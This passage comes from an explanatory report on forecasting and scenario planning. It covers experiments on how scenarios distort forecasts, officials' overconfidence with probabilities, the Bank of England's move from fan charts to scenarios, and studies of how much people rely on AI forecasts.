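Students who read scenarios made forecast errors about 40% larger than those who didn't, and they also made worse production decisions. The strength of the scenarios' language made no significant difference. Forecasting software using the same charts had an average error of 10.7 units. Making 125 of each product would have led to expected sales of 696.

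Goodwin and colleagues traced the poor production decisions to the poor forecasts. They replaced each student's forecasts with the software's, kept the student's margin above or below the forecast, and adjusted the totals to use the factory's full capacity. The difference between the groups was then no longer significant.

The forecasts were worse because of how the stories combined with the charts. People who forecast from a chart tend to give too much weight to the last point. If demand has just risen, the optimistic story matches the chart and the pessimistic one doesn't. The students seem to have accepted the matching story and discounted the other, which made the last point look like the start of a trend.

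Demand for the phone with the supplier problem had averaged about 122 units, then dropped to 99 in the final week. The statistical model that Goodwin and colleagues fitted to the students' answers implies that someone who saw only the chart would forecast about 99. Someone who had also read both stories would forecast about 92, even though the stories pointed in opposite directions. The right answer was 125.

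The students did not notice the damage. They rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in constructing forecasts.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because average demand stayed at 125 regardless of the story, so the stories contained no real information. In a real company, a dispute with a key supplier is a good reason to lower a sales forecast. But when a retailer asks an assistant for optimistic and pessimistic cases, the reply will often consist of general reasons why sales might go up or down, much like what the students read.

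Other experiments found that scenarios distort numerical forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes one in which people could adjust a statistical model's forecast of phone sales. Those who read an optimistic scenario made larger adjustments. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* covers two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a best or worst case had come true. Their answers depended on whether they had also read the opposite case, though this should make no difference. For example, a forecast of 1,800 heaters for a cold winter should stay the same whether or not the assistant also describes a mild one.

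### Why a detailed story feels likely

The cold-winter scenario for the heaters has three parts: a long freeze, a jump in gas prices, and families heating only one room. Suppose that the chance of a freeze is 20%, that gas prices jump in half of all freezes, and that families cut back in 60% of the cases in which both have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%.

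Each detail added to a scenario can only lower its probability, because every added event also has to happen. But the details make the scenario more convincing to readers, because they explain, for example, why demand would triple. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, described a woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

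A retailer who commits the fallacy would think the three-part story more likely than a freeze on its own. A retailer who avoids it can still underestimate the chance of high demand. If they correctly work out that the story has a 6% chance, but take this for the chance of high demand, they will order 1,000 heaters, because 6% is below the 15% threshold. But the table gives a 20% chance of a cold winter, and customers will want 1,800 heaters in any cold winter, even if gas prices don't change. The story is only one of several ways demand could reach that level, and the order should depend on their combined chance.

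Reading or imagining a story can also make people more confident in a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of a plausible way for it to happen. A written scenario supplies one. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Schnaars and Topol, who gave people past sales figures along with optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues also cite research in which people predicting how long a task would take concentrated on the optimistic scenario and disregarded the pessimistic one.

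### Do several scenarios cure overconfidence?

Managers are usually too sure of their forecasts, and a vivid story makes an unusual outcome feel more likely than it is. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) expected the second error to offset part of the first if managers read several such stories about different futures. In his experiments, MBA students gave a best guess for figures such as a profit margin or market share, with a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

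Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found a less encouraging result. They had 186 people read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast a quantity, such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population, over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

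The two results may be compatible, because a range and a confidence rating measure different things. The width of a range shows how far someone thinks the true value could be from their best guess, while a rating shows how much they trust that guess. Suppose the retailer first expects 1,000 customers, give or take 200, and after reading about freezes and bankruptcies says 1,000, give or take 600. The wider range expresses more uncertainty, but the retailer may also feel better informed and so trust the figure of 1,000 more. Kuhn and Sniezek drew this distinction, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were about the possible values.

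Schoemaker's study also has the weaker design of the two. He had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges simply because they answered a second time. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, add that he did not assign people to conditions at random. They tried to reproduce his finding in a similar experiment and failed. They also count the freight workshops as a failure to reproduce it, and doubt that the conjunction fallacy explains how scenarios work.

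The phone experiment did not support Schoemaker's idea either. Goodwin and colleagues used the students' stated probabilities to work out how much variation in demand each student expected. The true standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others. The students' answers implied about 5 or 6 for both kinds of product, and the groups with scenarios did no better than the group without them. Only six of the 408 answers overstated the spread.

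One reason may be the instruction that planners usually give. The standard workshop method asks people for extreme but "plausible" outcomes, on the theory that plausibility covers more ground than probability. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the wording on 264 people with university degrees. Participants studied diagrams of the causes behind British house prices, learned that the median price in August 2021 was £264,244, and gave a high and a low figure for a year later. Some had to give "probable" figures, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones. The experiment included simple and complex diagrams:

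| Instruction | Average gap between high and low figure, simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 |

"Plausible" widened the gap a little compared with "probable", and "surprising" roughly doubled it. On a second topic, monthly deaths from COVID-19, "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly. "Surprising" again gave the widest ranges, though probably in large part because of a few enormous guesses. The complexity of the diagram had no significant effect for either topic.

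A wide range is not necessarily a good one, and the experiment did not compare the figures with what happened. But people's ranges are so often too narrow that asking for surprises is probably an improvement. A retailer who asks for a "surprising" winter scenario is more likely to think of a rival chain going bankrupt than a retailer who asks for a "plausible" scenario.

### Framing and old habits

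Scenarios may also make people less sensitive to the wording of a choice. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses, as the emergency managers in the weather research did. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

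The first finding is stronger. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and the students in the phone experiment also thought well of the scenarios that had misled them. Derbyshire and colleagues add in their 2023 review that management students and an artificial task may not represent executives and their problems well.

In a more recent experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) measured what people did in a business simulation with many rounds, where players had to change strategy partway through to succeed. People tend to stick with a strategy that has worked before, even after it stops working. Players who analyzed several scenarios were more likely to change strategy. The analysis worked by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, and its effect depended on their earlier results.

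Stories can make another future believable, which may explain both this benefit and the harm in the phone experiment. This can help a manager give up a failing plan, but it can also lead a forecaster to believe that one bad week is the beginning of a collapse.

### Choosing an option and estimating a quantity

People choosing among long-range options need to know how each option would fare in different futures, and scenarios let them check. The freight experts could ask whether a new rail line would still be useful if trade moved to other ports. They could see that some investments would be useful in most futures and others in only one, without knowing how likely each future was. The fishery, the freight workshops and the business simulation all point to this kind of benefit. But in the fishery and the simulation, the researchers had designed the task so that the flexible or robust choice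 was the right one, and nobody can say yet whether the freight experts' new preferences were better than their old ones.

An estimate of a quantity averages over possible futures, so it depends on how much weight each future gets. Scenarios usually come without weights, so people supply their own. The experiments suggest they do this badly, favouring the story that fits the latest news or is easiest to picture.

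The retailer faces the same risk. Suppose the assistant has described a mild winter and a cold one, and the first week of November is warm. One week is little evidence about the whole winter, but it fits the mild scenario. If it leads the retailer to cut the chance of a cold winter from 20% to 10%, the order drops from 1,800 to 1,000, and the retailer gives up $4,000 on average. A cold week would do no harm here, because the order is already 1,800. If the heaters cost $40 and sold for $60, a cold week would be the greater risk, because the best order would be 1,000 and overestimating the chance of a cold winter would raise it.

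Scenario thinking doesn't always make estimates worse. In a multi-year forecasting tournament, the organisers trained some forecasters in probability and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. The scenario course covered best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare successful attempt to teach people to overcome their biases. That fits the idea that scenarios harm judgment most when nobody assigns them probabilities, but the comparison is loose because the tournament forecasters practised for years and the business students did the task once.

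How people receive the scenarios may also matter. The freight experts spent a day arguing about theirs, while the students read two short paragraphs per product. Goodwin and colleagues mention research in which people who wrote their own scenarios were less overconfident, and they suggest having two separate groups work from the optimistic and pessimistic cases before anyone sets production. An AI assistant normally gives people finished scenarios, as the researchers did in the phone experiment, where the scenarios did the most harm.

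## How do officials and executives use forecasts and scenarios in practice?

Most participants in the experiments so far risked only a small bonus. Officials and executives have to answer for their decisions, sometimes in public and often years later, and this affects which forecasts they ask for and how they use them. The best evidence comes from national security, where researchers have tested large numbers of officials, and from monetary policy, where the Bank of England publishes its forecasts along with each policymaker's reasons for their vote.

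### Words instead of numbers

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan. He wrote that they offered "the best prospect for success" but did not say how likely success was. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that the best available plan can still have too small a chance of working to be worth pursuing.

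Such vagueness is often official policy. American intelligence agencies give analysts lists of approved phrases, such as "likely" and "very unlikely", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its staff that it did not condone percentages. Defenders of this practice worry that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, so leaders will act on it too readily. They also worry that analysts who think in words will make mistakes translating their judgments into numbers.

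Friedman and colleagues tested both worries on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them around the rank of colonel, and on about 3,000 members of the public.

### How officials react to percentages

In the first experiment, people read short stories about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. In the hostage story, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a suspected compound, and that if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone then rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

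| Group | Stories | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |
| 208 officials, National War College | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

At Air University, officials who saw numbers supported waiting more strongly than those who did not (4.11 compared with 3.14), so the numbers did not make them rush to act.

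The officials' caution may be limited to certain cases. At the National War College, numbers made almost no difference to support for the drone strike or the aid. They lowered support for one version of the hostage rescue by 0.92. That was the only significant result among nine combinations of story and version, so it could be due to chance, but the Air University officials read the same version and reacted almost as strongly.

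Numbers may have made readers of the hostage story more cautious because they could multiply them. The rescue works only if the hostages are at the compound and the soldiers get them out alive, so its chance of success is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. Someone who reads "likely" and "very likely" can easily miss that the plan has only about an even chance of working. Friedman and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, and say the caution could also come from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers. They add that caution is not always right, because sometimes the best choice is to act on incomplete information.

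### When officials produce the numbers

In the second experiment, people estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two groups fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted each phrase into the average of the percentages given within its part of the scale, and rounded the percentages the same way.

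Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Their estimates were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used phrases. The least accurate officials accounted for most of the gap in scores. Among those who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference.

The size of the gap depends on how one translates the phrases into numbers, and one alternative method cuts it to 6%. People may also reserve "remote" for very rare events, although on this scale it covers every probability up to 14%. If so, the translation made people who used phrases look more cautious than they were.

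Officials thus seem to handle other people's percentages reasonably well but to be overconfident in their own. That is a reason to get the numbers from a person or AI with a good forecasting record.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied officials' estimates on a much larger scale. The participants were 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who attended four defence colleges. They made 63,130 estimates, mostly as percentages:

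| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote" chance | 12% |

When the officials Friedman studied were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer. Using approved phrases for probability did not fix the overconfidence, since nearly a third of the "almost certain" statements were false.

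Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement put to them was true. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110% and exceeded 100% in 244 of them.

Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several explanations. In 2002, American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and concluded that it was, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The analysts might have been less sure if they had asked which of the two uses was more likely.

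About two minutes of training improved officials' forecasts. At the start of the survey, a randomly chosen group read that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. But 0.274 is worse than the score for always answering 50%, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts because each official took the survey only once.

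These are quick survey answers, and official forecasts that go through an agency's review may be quite different. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. The Canadian analysts had time and colleagues to check their work, and may also have worried about the consequences of being wrong.

Friedman suggests that officials treat anything they think unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%, and apply the same correction to advice from others. That makes sense for advice from an overconfident colleague, but it can harm someone who has a calibrated forecast. Suppose a calibrated assistant gives the retailer a 10% chance of a cold winter. The best order is 1,000 heaters, because ordering 1,800 makes sense only if the chance is above 15%. If the retailer raises the 10% to 40% and orders 1,800, the shop earns $4,000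 less on average.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks, by contrast, routinely publish numerical forecasts. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the bank's interest rate to keep inflation at 2%. A change in the rate has most of its effect on inflation over the next year or two, so the committee has to act on a forecast. From 1996 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a fan chart.

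The committee agreed on the central path. It based the width of the bands on forecast errors over the previous ten years, then adjusted it by judgment. It also assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, even when its members did not believe they would. Outsiders had to infer the committee's own view of rates from the chart. If it showed inflation below 2% in two or three years, they concluded that the committee thought the path markets expected was too high.

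The Bank of England, like other central banks, failed to foresee the lasting rise in inflation that began in 2021, and it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had been about as accurate as those of its peers, but that its software and models were in poor shape. It made 12 recommendations.

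Bernanke recommended that the Bank replace the fan charts with alternative scenarios, published next to the central forecast, and put less emphasis on that forecast. He thought the fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and received little attention from the public. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* quotes his reasons for using scenarios, which were to inform the public about the risks and about how robust the committee's plans were.

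The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 recommendations. It explained that a single forecast had worked well while shocks were small. The committee could raise the rate when the forecast was above 2%, lower it when it was below, and use the same chart to explain the decision to the public. After the pandemic and the energy crisis, the Bank thought an approach that relied less on one path would hold up better. In a 2025 explanation of its approach, it added that relying on any single perspective would be risky.

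### The critics' case

Within weeks, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank, including former committee members, in *The Bernanke Review*. Chris Giles, the economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, called Bernanke's review "worse than a missed opportunity". He thought the real problem was that the Bank based its forecast on an interest rate path that the committee did not believe, and that Bernanke had seen this but put off dealing with it. He argued that if the Bank now disowned its central forecast and added some scenarios, people would know even less about how it was likely to respond to events. Journalists would keep asking which interest rates would bring inflation back to 2%, and he expected the Bank to avoid answering.

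Giles also wanted the Bank of England to examine its past errors in public, which it has since started to do with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, made the more technical objection that interest rates should depend on the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. Scenarios can illustrate the risks around the most likely path, but nobody can calculate that average from them. The retailer has the same problem with three winter scenarios that have no probabilities attached.

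Aikman, a former Bank economist, asked how anyone would hold the committee to account. With a fan chart, people can check over the years whether inflation fell inside each band as often as it should have, but he did not see how to do this with scenarios.

Charles Goodhart, a member of the first committee, thought choosing scenarios would be even more arbitrary than choosing the width of a fan, since there are so many possible scenarios. He also expected the public to seize on the middle one. He had considered using an even number of scenarios and no central forecast, but believed the "howl of rage" from politicians and the press would make that impossible. Some of the most important scenarios would also be awkward for a public body to publish, such as the result of an American election or a loss of confidence in Britain's public finances.

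Some of the fan chart's failings came from how the Bank used it. Goodhart noted that for several years the Bank had kept its two-year inflation fan symmetrical and the same width, so readers could learn little from it. Kate Barker, a committee member from 2001 to 2010, helped decide to widen the fans during the financial crisis, and recalled that it never seemed appropriate to say the committee had become less uncertain. She agreed that the charts had probably outlived their usefulness in their existing form, but wanted to keep a central path, perhaps with a better-designed fan. The later experiment by McMahon and colleagues supports her view, since the public understood fan charts better than most alternatives.

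Another economist, whom Aikman and Barwell quote anonymously, doubted that the format mattered much. The economist argued that the Bank had misjudged the economy, and that this mistake would have driven its decisions whether it used fan charts or scenarios.

### Three scenarios and nine votes

The Bank of England adopted its scenario approach in 2025. At first it published scenarios alongside a central forecast, as in the February *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026), which described the central path as a reasonable baseline for most committee members. After war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios in April and no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a sitting member of the committee, said in the speech *Central reservations* that the only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic.

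The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April based the scenarios on energy prices and on "second-round effects", which means firms and workers responding to expensive energy by raising other prices and wages:

| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow market expectations | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
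| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Strong | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The report also gave interest rate paths for each scenario under several simple rules, which partly answers Giles's question. In Scenario C, rates would have to be much higher than markets expected.

Each member then explained their vote in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026):

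| Member | View of the scenarios | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Bailey | Most weight on B, some on C | Hold at 3.75% |
| Sarah Breeden | Most weight on B, C unlikely | Hold |
| Swati Dhingra | All three in play | Hold |
| Megan Greene | Possibly between B and C | Hold |
| Clare Lombardelli | More weight on B, C plausible | Hold |
| Catherine Mann | Expects stronger second-round effects than the scenarios show | Hold |
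| Dave Ramsden | Equal weight on A and B, C not ruled out | Hold |
| Alan Taylor | Most weight close to A | Hold |
| Huw Pill | Risk of stronger second-round effects in all three | Raise to 4% |

The scenarios worked here partly as their advocates hope. Eight people who expected different futures agreed on the same decision, and the minutes state that policy should be robust across a range of scenarios. Holding was a robust option because market interest rates had already risen, which would restrain inflation while the committee waited for evidence. The committee could also change its mind at its next meeting in June. The retailer, who orders once, cannot wait for evidence in the same way.

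But the members still needed probabilities. Most described how much "weight" they put on each scenario, and none gave a number. A reader cannot tell whether Bailey's "most weight" on B means 50% or 80%, or whether Lombardelli means the same by "more weight". By contrast, Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), a stockbroker's note, reports that traders cut their estimate of the chance of a rate rise in June from 70% to about 60%.

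In June, Taylor indicated how unlikely Scenario C was. Bank staff had set its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied, so traders saw about a one-in-twenty chance of prices at least that high. Someone who gave equal weight to three lines on a chart would have greatly overestimated the danger.

Taylor also objected that energy prices and second-round effects both rose from scenario A to B to C, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed. Three settings for each allow nine combinations, of which the Bank had published three. When Taylor plotted all nine, energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, and second-round effects mattered mainly in the second and third years.

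The scenarios ran along a single scale from good to bad, which was also the weakness of the three heater winters. Three members favoured the middle scenario. They gave reasons, so their choice does not prove that they fell into the habit Shell's planners had noticed in managers, but the public may have.

### The return of the central forecast

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) had a central projection again, with scenarios beside it. In November the committee raised the rate to 4%. The summary of that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) leads with one expected path, in which inflation rises from 3.5% in September to about 5% by the middle of 2027.

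A peak of 5% lies between Scenario B and Scenario C. The Bank reported that energy prices had risen well above their July level but still saw little sign of second-round effects. So far, events resemble a combination that the April report left out, with a large energy shock and a weak response from wages and other prices. That may not last, since Taylor had warned that second-round effects would barely show in the first year.

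Taylor thinks the Bank never really gave up its central forecast. Staff build each scenario by changing some of the assumptions behind a central case, so an error in that case carries over to all of them. If the Bank does not say what it thinks is most likely, markets and commentators will supply their own view. He regards scenarios as a complement to the central forecast, and similarly defends the fan chart because the uncertainty remains when the Bank stops drawing it. He would give the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are, and would not always publish three.

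Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that the former committee members it asked in 2026 still considered the new approach the best one for such uncertain times. MNI's *BOE Needs More Varied Scenarios* reports that Charles Bean, a former deputy governor, and the economist Michael McMahon wanted the scenarios to differ more from one another. McMahon blamed the Bank's ageing forecasting system, which makes very different scenarios hard to produce.

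It is too early to say whether scenarios have improved the Bank of England's decisions, and nobody can observe what it would have decided in 2026 using a fan chart instead.

### Why forecasts go unused

Policymakers often ignore forecasts, whatever the format. Friedman writes that senior national security officials frequently rely on intuition and do not read careful intelligence reports. He gives the example of the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq assuming that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

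A forecast may not address a choice the reader has to make. The Bank's old central forecast described what would happen if interest rates followed the path markets expected, but the committee had to decide whether rates should follow that path. McChrystal's report did the opposite, recommending an option without giving its chance of success. US Army doctrine makes this omission easy, because it tells planners to find the action with the best chance of success but does not necessarily require them to estimate that chance. The simple policy rules in the Bank's April report came closer to what a decision maker needs, because they linked each scenario to an interest rate.

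The questions that are easiest to score are rarely the ones that matter most. Friedman mostly asked about facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, because he could mark the answers at once and give officials feedback. Important events in national security are rare, and judgments about them are often secret. The Bank's committee can check a forecast of energy prices against the market every day, but the strength of second-round effects, which divided its members in April, takes a year or more to become visible, and even then economists may disagree about it.

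Timing also limits how useful forecasts and scenarios are. The Bank forecasts inflation best over the next six months, when changing interest rates affects it least. Scenarios can arrive too late if staff have to create them during a crisis. Taylor points to the European Central Bank, which keeps a library of scenarios under constant review so that policymakers can use one as soon as a new risk appears.

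Concern about blame also influences the choice of format. Forecasters can reinterpret a vague forecast afterwards, which researchers call "elastic redefinition", but a percentage makes that harder. Giles suspected that this was why committee members refused to publish the interest rates they expected, and wrote that their main motive seemed to be to "cover their backs". Goodhart observed that politicians and the media want a central forecast because they can plan on it and blame the Bank if it is wrong. A range or a set of scenarios leaves them with more of the responsibility.

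### Inside companies

Companies publish nothing like the committee's minutes, so outsiders can rarely tell which forecasts executives received or whether they used them. As a result, there is little evidence that scenario planning improves a company's results. The best-known case, Shell in 1973, covers only one company in one crisis. Comparing companies that use scenarios with those that do not would not show whether scenarios help either, because large, successful companies can more easily afford planning departments and might have done better anyway.

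The problem of blame probably affects companies as much as governments. Suppose the retailer's buyer follows the forecast and orders 1,800 heaters. In a normal winter 800 are left over, and everyone can see $12,000 of worthless stock. In a mild winter it is $18,000. The buyer will look foolish in four winters out of five, even though the order was the best one.

A buyer who orders 1,000 heaters has stock left over only in mild winters. In a cold winter the shop misses $68,000 of profit on 800 more heaters it could have sold, but the accounts will show only that every heater sold. Buyers who care about their reputation will therefore order too few, however good the forecast is. To judge them fairly, the retailer would have to record the odds they had when they ordered and count the customers who left without a heater.

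## Do people rely too much on AI forecasts?

Overreliance means following advice more closely than its accuracy justifies, as when a buyer follows a bad forecast because an AI assistant gave it. A buyer who worries about blame will make the opposite mistake and order fewer heaters than a good forecast supports. Experiments have found overreliance in some tasks and too little reliance in others, so the answer depends largely on what people are forecasting and what help they would otherwise have had.

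Agreement with an AI does not prove reliance, because people may have reached the same answer alone. Where it can, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and records how often the person switched. Switching to good advice does not prove that reliance is appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that definition, people who accept everything an accurate system suggests may do well, but they are merely complying.

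That definition suits questions that already have an answer. The outcome of one winter cannot show whether a 20% forecast was right, so overreliance on forecasts is usually visible only over many decisions, or when people abandon a better forecast of their own for the AI's.

### Opposite results from two experiments

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some consulted their peers and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who consulted peers became more conservative and more accurate.

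Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, found that AI assistants helped. In November 2023 they asked 991 people online to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the number of commercial flights in operation, and the dollar's value in roubles. Everyone had a chat assistant, and each person had to use it at least once:

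- One group's assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then among OpenAI's best models, with instructions to behave like a superforecaster. It was to start from how often similar things had happened and to give a range around its estimate.
- A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened.
- The control group had a much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts at all.

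The table gives the average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| "Superforecaster" instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Of the two stronger assistants, the careful one cut errors by 24% and the overconfident one, which had bad instructions, by 28%. The overconfident assistant did better because of one question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, the enormous number of calculations its network performs per second. Many people may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low. The overconfident assistant led people to give much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant cut errors by 41% and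 the overconfident one by 29%, although Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave it out.

People do not seem to have simply copied the overconfident assistant. When the researchers asked it directly, it forecast nearly six times the true number of migrant arrivals, yet the people who used it were about as accurate on that question as the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may have come from discussing numbers with a capable model and thinking harder as a result.

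### Why the results differ

The two experiments compared AI with different alternatives, so both results could be true. Talking to a colleague may be better than asking ChatGPT, which may be better than asking a weak chatbot that refuses to forecast. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the managers who used ChatGPT also made worse forecasts than they had before using it. Schoenegger and colleagues did not collect earlier forecasts and had no group without AI. They accept that their data cannot rule out harm from AI assistants, though they think it unlikely.

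The tasks also differed. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide, so even a rough figure from an assistant helps. Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price could start from the current price, so an assistant may have added little except a story about the trend. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in a share's returns, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. In simulations, the models, like people, extended trends most when past values were least useful for predicting future ones, and this tendency was hard to remove.

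The Nvidia experiment is also weaker evidence about accuracy than its size implies, because all 300 participants forecast the same share price. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The other experiment asked six questions, so its results depend somewhat less on any single outcome. The finding that the managers became more optimistic is more reliable, because it does not depend on what the share price did afterwards.

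The choice of model probably mattered less than the task, since even the assistant with deliberately bad instructions helped. Both experiments are old for this field. GPT-4-Turbo was tested without internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, while the best AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on short-range questions.

The heater order partly resembles both tasks. A new shop owner who has no idea how many heaters people buy would gain from almost any sensible figure. An owner with years of sales records has more to lose, because one winter's weather does little to predict the next. If two mild winters lead the owner and the assistant to expect a third, and the shop orders 600 heaters, it gives up $26,000 on average.

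### Planners who correct the AI

Large retailers employ demand planners, who review and adjust a computer's sales forecasts before anyone places an order. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied how planners respond to forecasts from an AI system instead of a traditional statistical model. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from one to the other.

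In the laboratory, the label "AI" made no significant difference by itself. At the retailer, planners made larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts than to the old model's. The field result is harder to interpret because switching forecasting systems changes more than the label. In both settings, people corrected poor forecasts more heavily when they came from AI. McKinley and colleagues think this is because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. People also adjusted forecasts less as a system improved, so they were paying attention to its record.

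Larger corrections are useful only if planners have information that the system lacks, such as news that a supplier's workers are on strike. *Forecast value added in demand planning* found only weak evidence that planners used such information, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Raising a forecast tended to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large.

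A planner who fears empty shelves should raise the order and leave the forecast unchanged. If the planner inflates the forecast and then adds a margin for missed sales, the order accounts for the same risk twice.

Other experiments find too little reliance. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people weigh advice partly by its reliability but often ignore or underweight good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. When people overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so they would have done better always following the AI. Changing how the advice looked changed how often people agreed with it but hardly improved their ability to spot bad advice.

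### Does it matter who gives the number?

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager for a university course assignment. In each round, players made a forecast, such as the number of applications for a grant, saw a recommended number, and then made a final forecast. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance but told players that the numbers came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

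Liu and Sinchaisri then estimated how much weight players gave the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weights were 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal assistant and the human expert. These estimates are uncertain enough that the three weights could be equal, and a second way of calculating them gave the human expert the highest weight. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that people follow a number more closely because it comes from AI.

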